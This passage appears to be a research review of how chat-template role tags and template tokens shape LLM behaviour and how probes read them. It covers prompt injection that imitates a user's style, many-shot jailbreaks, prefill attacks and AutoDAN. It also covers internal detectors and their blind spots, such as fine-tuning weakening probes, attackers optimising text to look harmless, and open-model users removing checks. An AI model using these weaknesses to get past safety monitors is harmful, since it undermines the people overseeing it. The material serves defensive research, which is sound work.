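Role tags seem to affect how models represent roles internally, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in that representation is too strong. In gpt-oss-120b, the user score was 23 times the tool score under user tags and 8 times under tool tags. The ratio fell from 17 to 4 in Nemotron and from 20 to 4 in Qwen3. These ratios of averages are rough, but they suggest that the tag shifts the odds by a factor of three to five. That is too little to outweigh a style so clearly typical of a user, but it could easily determine which role the model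 assigns to text with no distinctive style.

A tool tag therefore offers little protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material such as a webpage, if the commands read like a user's request. A mismatch between the tag and the probe's output might help to detect them.

The system role depends more on position than on style. In tests on gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. That prompt scored about 5% for the system role, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. The model has probably seen few system prompts in the middle of shuffled, untagged text, so this test may understate what the tag does in ordinary use. But even when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, the score fell quickly with position.

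### The same claim under different labels

In their self-correction experiments, Chen and colleagues changed the label on a claim while keeping its text constant. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the problems on which the model failed to correct it unprompted. They then repeated the claim under another label, asked the model to audit its reasoning, and counted how often it explicitly rejected the claim. At least one label significantly raised the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

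For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on arithmetic, several of their experiments used the same 30 problems, so the results can go in one table.

| Where the claim appears | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Only in the original reasoning | 16.7% |
| Again in the reasoning | 23.3% |
| Again, in bare brackets | 33.3% |
| Again, after a text prefix | 36.7% |
| Again, in an XML-style tag with no role | 40.0% |
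| Again, as a user message | 43.3% |
| Again, as a tool response | 43.3% |
| Again, in a system message with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Again, in a system message with a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

The "memory" tag scored 30 points higher than the XML-style tag. Most of the gain comes from the word "memory", which is ordinary text inside the message. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the role, but a system message with a nonsense tag did no better than the wrappers with no role, so the system marker alone seems to add nothing here. The user and tool roles beat the XML-style tag by only one problem out of 30.

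The results for Llama 3.3 70B are better evidence that the role matters. On arithmetic, the model explicitly rejected the claim in 60.0% of trials when the claim came in a user message and in 3.3% when it came in a tool response. In both cases, the claim was in a separate message. However, the tool response named a calculator as its source, and a model could reasonably contradict a calculator less often than a user.

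The label mostly changed what the models wrote about the error. Llama reached the right final answer in 86.7% of the tool trials, although it almost never mentioned the error. No relabelling produced a statistically significant change in either model's final answers compared with the original condition.

Final answers did change in the reverse experiment. On problems that Qwen2.5 had originally solved, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside. The role tag may not be the only reason, because the model continues from a claim in its reasoning, while a separate message interrupts the calculation. An instruction to treat the "memory" as true and not verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%, so ordinary words can easily remove whatever protection the label gives.

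### Why a weak tag can affect behaviour

These results are compatible with those from the role probes. Ye and colleagues tested a tag that conflicted with a strong style, while Chen and colleagues compared tags on identical text. An equation's style reveals little about its author, so even a weak tag might be enough to change the result.

When generating a reply, the model can also attend directly to the marker. Ye and colleagues measured speaker identity only at the tokens inside the tags. Those tokens could look like a user's writing while a later attention head still picks up "tool" from the marker before them, and the model's behaviour could depend on either signal. When Qwen2.5 rejects a claim with words like "the memory says", it must have picked up the label somewhere, probably from the label's own tokens.

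A new message also gives the model something separate to respond to, which Chen and colleagues call addressability. Chat training contains many replies to other people's messages and presumably far fewer to sentences in the model's own reasoning. Addressability would also explain why brackets helped, since they set the claim apart without assigning it to a speaker.

Chen and colleagues also looked for an internal difference. They averaged the final-layer vectors over the relabelled claim and the audit request, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would reject the claim. Its accuracy was 57.3%, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. The result is little evidence about where the label acts, because averaging over a whole message could easily hide a signal at one or two markers. Patching the state at the role marker while leaving the claim's vectors unchanged would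 separate the marker's direct effect from its effect on those vectors.

### Predicting compliance before the reply

If a model stores the instructions it is following at the closing template tokens, a probe on those tokens should be able to predict whether it will comply. In the closest study, *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether the reply would obey a constraint. The probes reached AUCs between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but were close to chance on new kinds of instruction.

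This pattern is evidence against a general signal for "I will follow this instruction". For example, if there were one, a probe trained on formatting rules should work to some extent on banned words. The probes may instead have learned which tasks make a particular constraint hard to satisfy. Steering along the probe direction improved compliance only slightly. Heo and colleagues didn't separate the template tokens from the rest of the prompt, so their results don't show whether the template matters.

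Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes on the closing template tokens to predict success on mathematics and coding problems. For each probe, they chose the best layer and the best position among the last few template tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, they tried to predict whether the most common answer in five attempts at a mathematics problem would be correct.

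| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe AUC | AUC from word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe does better than a classifier that sees only the problem's wording, so the template tokens contain useful information about difficulty. As the model reasons for longer, more of what determines its success happens after the template, and the probe gets worse. A small nonlinear probe recovered much of the loss at high effort, with an AUC of 0.76, so the information may also become harder for a linear probe to extract. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't compare the template with the last instruction token, which might do equally well, and they don't change the vectors to test whether the model uses them.

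A model might also plan the length of its reply in advance. *LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, trained probes at the first generated token and found that they could predict the final length, mainly from around layer 10. It treats this as evidence of a plan, but if replies usually match the length requested in the prompt, a probe that recovers the requested number will also predict the final length. Replies that miss the requested length would make a better test, because a real plan should predict the actual length rather than the requested length.

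Interventions give a better idea of when an instruction takes effect. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patched the keyword of an instruction at different layers of Llama models and recorded how often the answer flipped. Beyond a certain layer, patching the keyword rarely changed the answer, presumably because its information had already reached other positions. Patching at the answer position affected the answer only after that layer, and less strongly, so the instruction's influence must also have spread to positions besides these two. The closing template tokens are candidates, but so are the other words of the prompt.

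Role probes can also predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the probes' system score to their user score, measured before the reply began, predicted whether the model would follow the user with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. This is moderate evidence that who the model represents as speaking matters for which instruction it follows. But Ye and colleagues trained these probes on message text and not on the markers, so the result doesn't suggest that a marker stores the winning instruction.

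### System prompts in long conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises evidence that models can drift from their system prompt within eight rounds, and cites newer work in which several kinds of model complied less as conversations got longer.

The usual explanation is that the system prompt loses attention. If a prompt has $P$ tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly, then after $t$ more tokens the prompt's share is

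$$\frac{P}{P+t}.$$

Real heads don't spread their attention evenly across tokens. If they did, a 50-token system prompt would get half of the attention after 50 more tokens and 1% after 4,950. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. Attention to the system prompt dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within them. Evenly spread attention would also fall within turns, so something about the change of turn seems to matter. It could be the markers between turns or the new user message drawing the head's attention.

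Attention is also an unreliable measure of influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured influence more directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text, so any remaining difference between the internal states had to come from the prompts. That difference shrank approximately as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens of shared text. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first few layers. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about 6% of what it was after 10.

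Xiang found that in a trained Pythia model, the first token and the delimiters inside the prompt received most of the attention but carried no information specific to the prompt. A head could therefore keep attending to the start of a conversation without retrieving its instructions. The pretrained models Xiang tested had no chat training and the prompts had no role markers, so system markers in a chat model might behave differently. Still, the result fits the evidence that heavily attended delimiters mostly supply a constant.

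A model can keep following an instruction even when the effect on its internal state is small. Xiang told the 1.5-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5 to answer only in French, then had a user write to it in English for eight turns. The French share of the replies was 90% in the first turn and between 81% and 87% afterwards, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout.

The model's own replies probably help preserve the instruction. Once it has answered in French, those replies can keep it answering in French even if it barely attends to the system prompt. In another test by Xiang, two models generated text freely from pairs of prompts. After 512 tokens, a classifier given only a short window of the text could still identify the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy. It could no longer recover a changed detail, a paraphrase or the genre. Ordinary replies provide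 no such reminder of an instruction that leaves no trace in them, such as never to reveal a password.

Work on drift measures the model's behaviour or its attention to the words of the system prompt, and almost none of it examines template tokens. The proposed remedies usually repeat the instruction or increase attention to it. No study of drift seems to have replaced the cached state at the end of the system message without changing the message's words.

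### Marking the role on every token

With ordinary delimiters, a model can determine a token's role only by attending to a marker elsewhere or by inferring it from style and position. Some designs add role information to every token's vector before the first layer, so the model doesn't need attention to identify the role.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) sorts all text into four segments: system instructions, user instructions, third-party data and the model's own output. Each segment has a learned vector $g$, and the model receives

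$$x_i = e(\text{token}_i) + g(\text{segment}_i),$$

where $e$ is the usual vector for the token. The word "delete" thus enters the model as a slightly different vector in a user's message and in a webpage.

*ASIDE* (2025) distinguishes only instructions from data. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged and applies a fixed rotation $R$ to data tokens:

$$x_i = R\,e(\text{token}_i), \qquad R^{\top} R = I.$$

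A rotation preserves lengths and the angles between vectors, so the embeddings of data tokens keep the same relations to one another. In two dimensions, a quarter turn would take the vector (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. Learning a separate vector for each word in each role would double the size of the embedding layer, while a fixed rotation adds no learned parameters. The software still has to know which text is data, and *ASIDE* does not address how a general-purpose assistant would work this out at runtime.

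A third approach adds a constant vector throughout each turn. In preliminary experiments on Llama 3, researchers added the model's own vector for the word "user" at every user token and its vector for "assistant" at every assistant token. They tested this on many-shot jailbreaks, in which one user message contains a long series of invented exchanges where an assistant misbehaves. The negative log-likelihood of the model joining in falls roughly as

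$$-\log p \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of invented exchanges. Earlier work had found that ordinary fine-tuning raises $C$ but doesn't change $k$, so an attacker can make up for it with more examples. A smaller $k$ is more valuable. At $k = 0.5$, four times as many examples halve the negative log-likelihood, while at $k = 0.25$ it takes sixteen times as many.

The role vectors reduced $k$. Without further training, they also made the proper responses less likely, but fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples removed this side effect. Fine-tuning on the same examples without role vectors worked less well and sometimes made the problem worse. Adding the vectors at nearly every layer worked better than adding them only at the input.

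However, the version that acted at nearly every layer also made the model worse at continuing number sequences, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. That task doesn't involve speakers, but like the jailbreak, it depends on picking up a pattern from the prompt. Part of the protection may therefore come from weakening that ability in general. The input-only version harmed performance on number sequences less and also gave less protection.

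These designs address two weaknesses of delimiters. The role signal is as strong at the thousandth token of a message as at the first, and nobody can forge it by writing text, because the software adds it separately. But role probes could already detect the ordinary tag in neutral text, and the models still gave more weight to style, which suggests that a missing signal isn't the main problem. A model could also give style more weight than a role vector, or learn early in fine-tuning to cancel the vector out. Training would have to include many cases where style and role disagree and only the role gives the right answer. If that training worked, text written in a user's style but marked as tool data should lose most of its user score on the role probes.

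## Reading template tokens to detect harm

A detector can use the information at a template token whether or not the model uses it. Several detectors read a chat model's internal state at or near the assistant header. Some detect harmful requests or replies, and others detect malicious instructions hidden in documents. One of the most accurate inserts a new assistant header into a half-written reply, and the vector at that header separates harmful replies from harmless ones almost perfectly.

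The best guard models, which read only the text, detect harmful replies about as well as detectors that read an inserted header. The header therefore seems to let a detector read, with little compute, information that is also available elsewhere. The header's vector also can't show what the model had already stored, because the model computes that vector only when the detector inserts the header.

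### Inserting a header into a half-written reply

Chat models refuse mostly in their opening words. In a prefill attack, the attacker therefore writes the start of the assistant's reply and has the model continue it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, describe a defence that checks the reply as the model writes it:

1. Every 25 to 100 tokens, the software makes a copy of the stream, reusing the key-value cache.
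2. It adds the assistant header to the copy, as if a new reply were about to begin.
3. In one version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the software looks for a refusal. In the other, the model writes nothing, and a linear probe classifies the vector at one of the header's tokens.
4. If either check finds a problem, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original continues with no header in it.

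To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues took about 30,000 conversations, a third of them with harmful replies. They inserted the header after every 25 tokens of each reply, up to 500 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time on held-out conversations in every model family they tested, whereas always answering "harmless" would be right 67% of the time. Probes on the last generated token did substantially worse.

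Among the different tokens inserted in Llama 3.1 8B, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal of harm, sometimes clearer than the last token of the full header. The end-of-turn token also worked far better than a newline. Because the newline had access to the same text, this is decent evidence that the effect is partly specific to template tokens.

### Results beside other defences

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The AdvBench and HEx-PHI columns give the share of harmful requests that each defence stopped after a 500-token harmful prefill. The other two columns give the share of harmless prompts that each defence refused or flagged. XSTest prompts are harmless but sound dangerous.

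| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Training to refuse mid-reply | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Inserted header, short continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
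| Inserted header, linear probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Granite Guardian, a separate model with no access to Gemma's vectors, missed only about two of AdvBench's 520 requests. Asking Gemma about its own reply worked nearly as well. So the text alone is enough to detect almost all of these attacks.

The probe's clearest advantage is its low rate of false alarms, although a fairer test would compare detection rates with every detector set to the same false-alarm rate. Its 0.4% false-alarm rate on XSTest counts only the probe's own flags. Gemma refuses 14% of those prompts without any defence, and adding a probe doesn't change that.

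A low rate is harder to achieve than it looks, because the software checks each reply many times. If 0.5% of checks on harmless text gave a false alarm, independently of one another, then 40 checks would stop

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless replies. The probe's errors on harmless text must be much rarer than that, or concentrated in a few replies.

The probe could do well on the prefill test partly by recognising one model's style. The harmful training replies and the harmful test prefills all came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer anything, while the harmless training replies came from other collections.

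Jailbreak prompts are a better test because the protected model writes the harmful reply itself. Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if the defence never intervened. The table gives the average success rate.

| Model | No defence | Asking the model | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian | Header, continuation | Header, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
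| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |

The probe still works well, so it must detect more than the GPT model's style. Granite Guardian does slightly better in all four models.

In Ministral, the probe detects nearly all harmful replies, but the model often fails to refuse after the inserted header. The header's vector separates harmful replies from harmless ones even when the model goes on to comply. The same gap appears at the end of the prompt, where harm is also detectable without the model refusing.

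Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is. That is roughly the time needed to generate one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to generation time. The version that continues the copy generates up to 20 extra tokens per check. Zhang and colleagues report that an external guard model needs nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token reply, but the gap might be smaller in a well-built system, since the guard could also keep a cache between checks.

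### Why a fresh marker is easy to read

Part of the explanation is probably that the marker is always the same token. At a content token, the word itself varies between replies, which adds noise to a probe's scores. Suppose harmful and harmless replies differ by $\Delta$ along the probe's direction, and the scores vary for two independent reasons, the token's identity and everything else. The separation is then

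$$d' = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{token}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{other}}^2}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\Delta = 2$, $\sigma_{\text{token}} = 1.5$ and $\sigma_{\text{other}} = 0.5$. Then $d'$ is about 1.3, and for normally distributed scores and groups of equal size, the best threshold would be right about 74% of the time. Using the same token every time would remove $\sigma_{\text{token}}$, raising $d'$ to 4 and accuracy to about 98%.

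This can't be the whole explanation, because an inserted newline is also the same token every time, and it did worse. Chat training probably explains the rest. In training, the assistant header comes just before a reply whose first words depend on whether the request is acceptable, so gathering that information at the header helps the model predict the reply. A newline in the middle of a reply usually precedes only the next sentence or list item. Inserting the user's header instead would help show whether the marker has to start an assistant reply or only has to end the current one.

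### Stored state or new computation?

The model computes the inserted header's vector during the check, from the cached keys and values of the request, the original header and the reply so far. So the detector could work just as well if the original header's vectors encoded nothing about harm.

There is some evidence that much of the information about harm comes from the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the header immediately after the prompt and became easier to separate at inserted headers as the reply grew. The causal mask fixes the original header's vector before the reply begins, so the improvement must come from the reply. They show this with two-dimensional projections of the vectors, which can be misleading, but the result is expected because several paragraphs of instructions for making a weapon are better evidence of harm than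 a disguised request.

They also found that several features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 were almost inactive throughout a harmful continuation, then rose sharply at the inserted word "model" and the newline after it. This looks like a new computation, although the evidence comes from one prompt and from features learned on the base model. A judgement stored at the original header could also contribute without being active at every later token. Blocking the inserted header's attention to the original template tokens would test this. If the probe's accuracy stayed the same, the detector wouldn't need anything stored there.

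Zhang and colleagues describe the method as unlocking safety that is innate to the model. A more modest description is that the model can classify the text so far when a new reply is about to begin. An ordinary reply doesn't contain the tokens that mark the start of a new one, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses a judgement of harm while it writes.

### Latent Guard and Sentinel

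Two other detectors act before the reply starts. Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on their two-position finding, classifies a request by whether its vector at the last instruction token falls in the harmful or the harmless cluster. They tested it on successful jailbreaks, harmful requests that the models answered, and harmless requests that the models refused. On prompts that try to persuade Qwen2 to comply, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

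Even in one of its best results, Latent Guard misses a quarter of the prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe it as competitive with Llama Guard 3 over the whole set of tests. Mishra and colleagues found that rewording the prompts weakens its signal.

One practical advantage of the last instruction token over the template is that its harmfulness signal changes less under benign fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last instruction token, the separation between harmful and harmless requests stayed between 97% and 113% of its original size. At the last closing template token, the 84 versions that had become more willing to answer harmful requests kept a median of only 38% of the original separation.

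With the original threshold, the template probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in those versions, compared with at most 3% for the instruction probe. The template probe still ranked requests well, with an AUC of at least 0.981, so a new threshold would restore most of the lost detection. Some change at this token is unavoidable, because fine-tuning on answers retrains the position that predicts the first word. Even a probe for request length separated requests less well there.

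Sentinel, by Weng and colleagues, combines two scores that it computes before the first token of the reply:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_P} \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_D} \mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell.$$

The perception score $P$ averages the standardised outputs of harmfulness probes on selected attention layers. The decision score $D$ averages how strongly selected MLPs write towards refusal words. Plainly harmful requests that the model refuses tend to score high on both, and ordinary requests low on both. One jailbreak method, which disguises the request, had the lowest $P$ and a fairly low $D$. Two other jailbreak methods had a higher $P$, but their $D$ was still low.

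A classifier uses the features behind these scores to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither. Weng and colleagues tested Sentinel in eight models. The error rates are so high because they tested it on jailbreaks that had already worked and harmless requests that the models had refused.

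| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 88.73% | 61.57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.58% | 92.53% | 40.06% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.45% | 85.24% | 39.53% |
| Sentinel, $P$ only | 39.94% | 74.32% | 38.09% |
| Sentinel, $D$ only | 37.15% | 67.47% | 34.96% |
| Sentinel, both | 35.17% | 55.72% | 30.34% |

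The average also includes wrong refusals of ordinary requests, which were rare for every method. Using both scores works better than using either alone, so they seem to carry different information. The comparison with Llama Guard is less fair because a guard model can only block requests and can't fix a wrong refusal, whereas Sentinel can make the model more likely to answer. Llama Guard was better at stopping jailbreaks.

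In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that recognising a harmful request and predicting the reply are separate tasks. They trained a probe for each on Llama 3.1 8B. For a request to depict domestic violence, which the model refused, the probe for harmful requests gave 0.998 and the probe for unsafe replies gave 0.069. The second probe read only the final prompt token. Among harmful requests alone, it achieved an AUC of 0.973 in predicting which ones would get an unsafe reply. So a probe at the end of the prompt can predict either whether the request is harmful or whether the reply will be unsafe, and do it well, depending on its training labels.

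### Internal signals for prompt-injection detection

The choice of labels matters for prompt injection too. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five internal signals in Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents in the same template, so no detector could tell them apart by format. The table gives each signal's AUC for distinguishing attacks from harmless documents, with separate results for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't.

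| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection in a tool output | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention from the last token to the document | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe on the document | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
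| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The two probes in the first rows both read the last closing template token, but one is better at detecting attacks that fail and the other at detecting attacks that succeed. They use different layers and training data, so the token position alone doesn't determine what a probe measures. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to recognise and resist, while attention to the document is closer to what makes an attack work.

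The wording of the attacks may explain part of the pattern. To get enough successful attacks on Gemma, Gupta and Tembey strengthened 234 of the 569 with added text that told the model to obey the document. A detector that responds to such text would be more likely to flag successful attacks. For Qwen they replaced only 53 of 800, and the gap for attention was just as large, so wording can't explain the whole pattern.

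With matched templates, overall AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Gupta and Tembey give no clean before-and-after comparison to show how much matching lowered these scores. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, using probes at the last token before an agent's reply in six models. The median AUC was 0.99 in the usual test, which compares moments just after an injection with other moments in attacked conversations. It was 0.87 when they compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection.

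At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of those clean moments and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. A classifier using only seven numbers about position and length, with no data from the model, scored at least 0.96 on the usual test in familiar applications. The probes had evidently learned where injections tend to occur in a conversation and what they look like.

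Adding matched harmless examples to the training data fixed much of this problem. Together with a different classifier, these examples raised the AUC against clean moments to 0.98 and cut false alarms to 17% on clean moments and 11% on look-alikes. In applications that were not in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but at the same threshold the new probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the old probes.

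### Unfamiliar prompts and determined attackers

A probe that reads only the end of a prompt can miss a harmful request inside a jailbreak template. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain requests in three models. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and they flagged 23% to 36% of harmless XSTest prompts. Whenever Doda could locate the original request inside a missed prompt, the probe detected it there. So the last token doesn't reliably carry information about harm earlier in the prompt, at least in a form these probes can detect. Using the highest score from any token doesn't solve the problem, because that flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

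A probe at the end of the prompt can't detect a prefilled reply, because the reply comes after the tokens the probe reads. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that five defences that base their decisions on the prompt all failed against prefill attacks, and proposes reading the first few generated tokens instead.

Probing an inserted header avoids this problem, but fine-tuning the model can weaken the probe. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on harmless instructions for 1,000 steps, their probe still stopped over 99% of attacks that used a 100-token prefill. It did much worse on jailbreak prompts. One such attack, AutoDAN, succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% after 500 steps. Some of those successes may have been harmless replies, since any reply the probe didn't flag counted as a success.

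None of these jailbreaks targeted the probe. Li and colleagues tested that threat by altering a model's internal vectors, within set limits, to mislead their probes. In all ten configurations they tested, harmful requests then tended to score lower than harmless ones. This is close to a worst case, because someone who can only send text has far less control over those vectors. But Kale and Vishwanath cite work showing that attackers who know about a probe can optimise their text to make the internal vectors look harmless.

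Developers also have to retrain or at least recheck these detectors when a template changes. The probe for inserted headers, for example, reads the token "assistant" in Llama 3.1, "model" in Gemma 2 and the marker just before the message text in gpt-oss, each at its own layer.

Most of the methods also need access to the model's internal vectors, which many commercial services don't provide. For Claude Sonnet 4, Zhang and colleagues could only imitate the inserted header, by adding an assistant message containing the word "assistant". Refusals still rose from at most about 15% under long prefills to at least 90%. But the provider has to run the check, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can remove it.

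## Changing the state at template positions

Developers can change a chat model's behaviour without rewriting its prompt by editing the state it stores at a template token. A single edit before the reply begins can alter the style of the whole reply with almost no extra computation. But the best results on harmful requests come from methods that act throughout the reply or retrain the model, and these results don't show that the template is the best place to intervene.

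To be safe, such an edit should have the intended effect, leave other behaviour unchanged, and preserve the model's ability at ordinary tasks. It should also keep working in long replies and on unfamiliar prompts. Achieving the intended effect is not enough by itself, since a model could resist all jailbreaks by refusing every request.

### One edit to the key-value cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, try to make small models reason step by step. They build pairs of prompts that contain solved examples followed by a question. One prompt in each pair shows the reasoning in its examples, and the other shows only the answers. At every layer, they record the key $k$ and value $v$ of the last prompt token, usually the last closing template token, and average the differences over $N$ pairs:

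$$S^k_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum (k^+_\ell - k^-_\ell), \qquad S^v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum (v^+_\ell - v^-_\ell).$$

When a new question arrives, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the software then edits that token's cache entry once:

$$k^*_\ell = k_\ell + c^k S^k_\ell, \qquad v^*_\ell = v_\ell + c^v S^v_\ell.$$

Later tokens attend to the edited entry. If a head gives the position 5% of its attention weight and $c^v$ is 6, the value edit adds $0.3\,S^v$ to the head's output. The key edit changes how much weight the head gives the position.

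The model normally predicts the first word of the reply in the same pass that creates this cache entry, so the edit would come too late to affect that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a newline, after the template. The edit can then affect the reply only through attention to the template position. Such an effect is good evidence that a strong signal at that position can influence later tokens, but not that they normally get an instruction from it.

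The clearest effect is on reply length. Llama 3.1 8B's replies grew from 156 to 297 tokens, averaged over four tests, compared with 175 when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Accuracy changed much less. The table shows averages across six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters.

| Test | No change | Step-by-step prompt | Steering at every step | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
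| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.1% | 50.9% | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 65.9% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

Cache steering did better than steering at every step in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and test, by about one point on average. It did about as well as the extra sentence in the prompt. Gains this small are weak evidence, because Belitsky and colleagues searched for good settings for each model and test. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 55.8% when only the number of solved examples in each prompt changed. Llama 3.1 70B gained more on a set of harder mathematics problems, rising from 66.2% to 73.6%.

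Cache steering edits one position in every layer, while the method it is compared with edits one layer at every generated token, so any advantage could come from editing fewer positions or more layers. The time saving is clearer, since cache steering takes about 10 milliseconds per token instead of 15.

Longer reasoning sometimes made answers worse. Llama 3.2 1B's original answer was that the windscreen wiper made cars safer in bad weather. After cache steering, it generated several paragraphs of reasoning, and its final answer was that wipers kept people from driving too fast.

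The strength of the vectors is also a problem. Vectors for different reasoning styles produced step-by-step answers 95% of the time but labelled deductions only 15% of the time. For a third style, the model often repeated "Strategy:" in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues used the same strength for every style and suspect it was too high for this one.

### Where steered text breaks down

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) edits only the cached values. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position but leave the values unrotated, so subtracting keys from different positions mixes content and position. When Pustovit edited both keys and values at a strength of 1, only 27% of outputs were coherent.

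This is compatible with the results of Belitsky and colleagues, who changed keys only slightly. In their tests, reducing the key coefficient from 0.4 to zero made little difference, so the changes to the values probably produced most of the effect.

Pustovit built a vector from 30 pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and the other careless, and added it to a cached prefix:

$$V^* = V + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}).$$

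The edit covers the prefix, not just one template token. The table shows how many error-handling patterns the model's code contained, on a scale from 0 to 9, and how often the code was syntactically valid.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Qwen3 8B score | Valid | Llama 3.1 8B score | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
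| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.20 | 27% |

Qwen works best at a strength of 2 and collapses by 3. Llama tolerates higher strengths, so a setting that is safe for one model can ruin another. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only 15 coding tasks. Putting the examples in the prompt as text worked much better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80.

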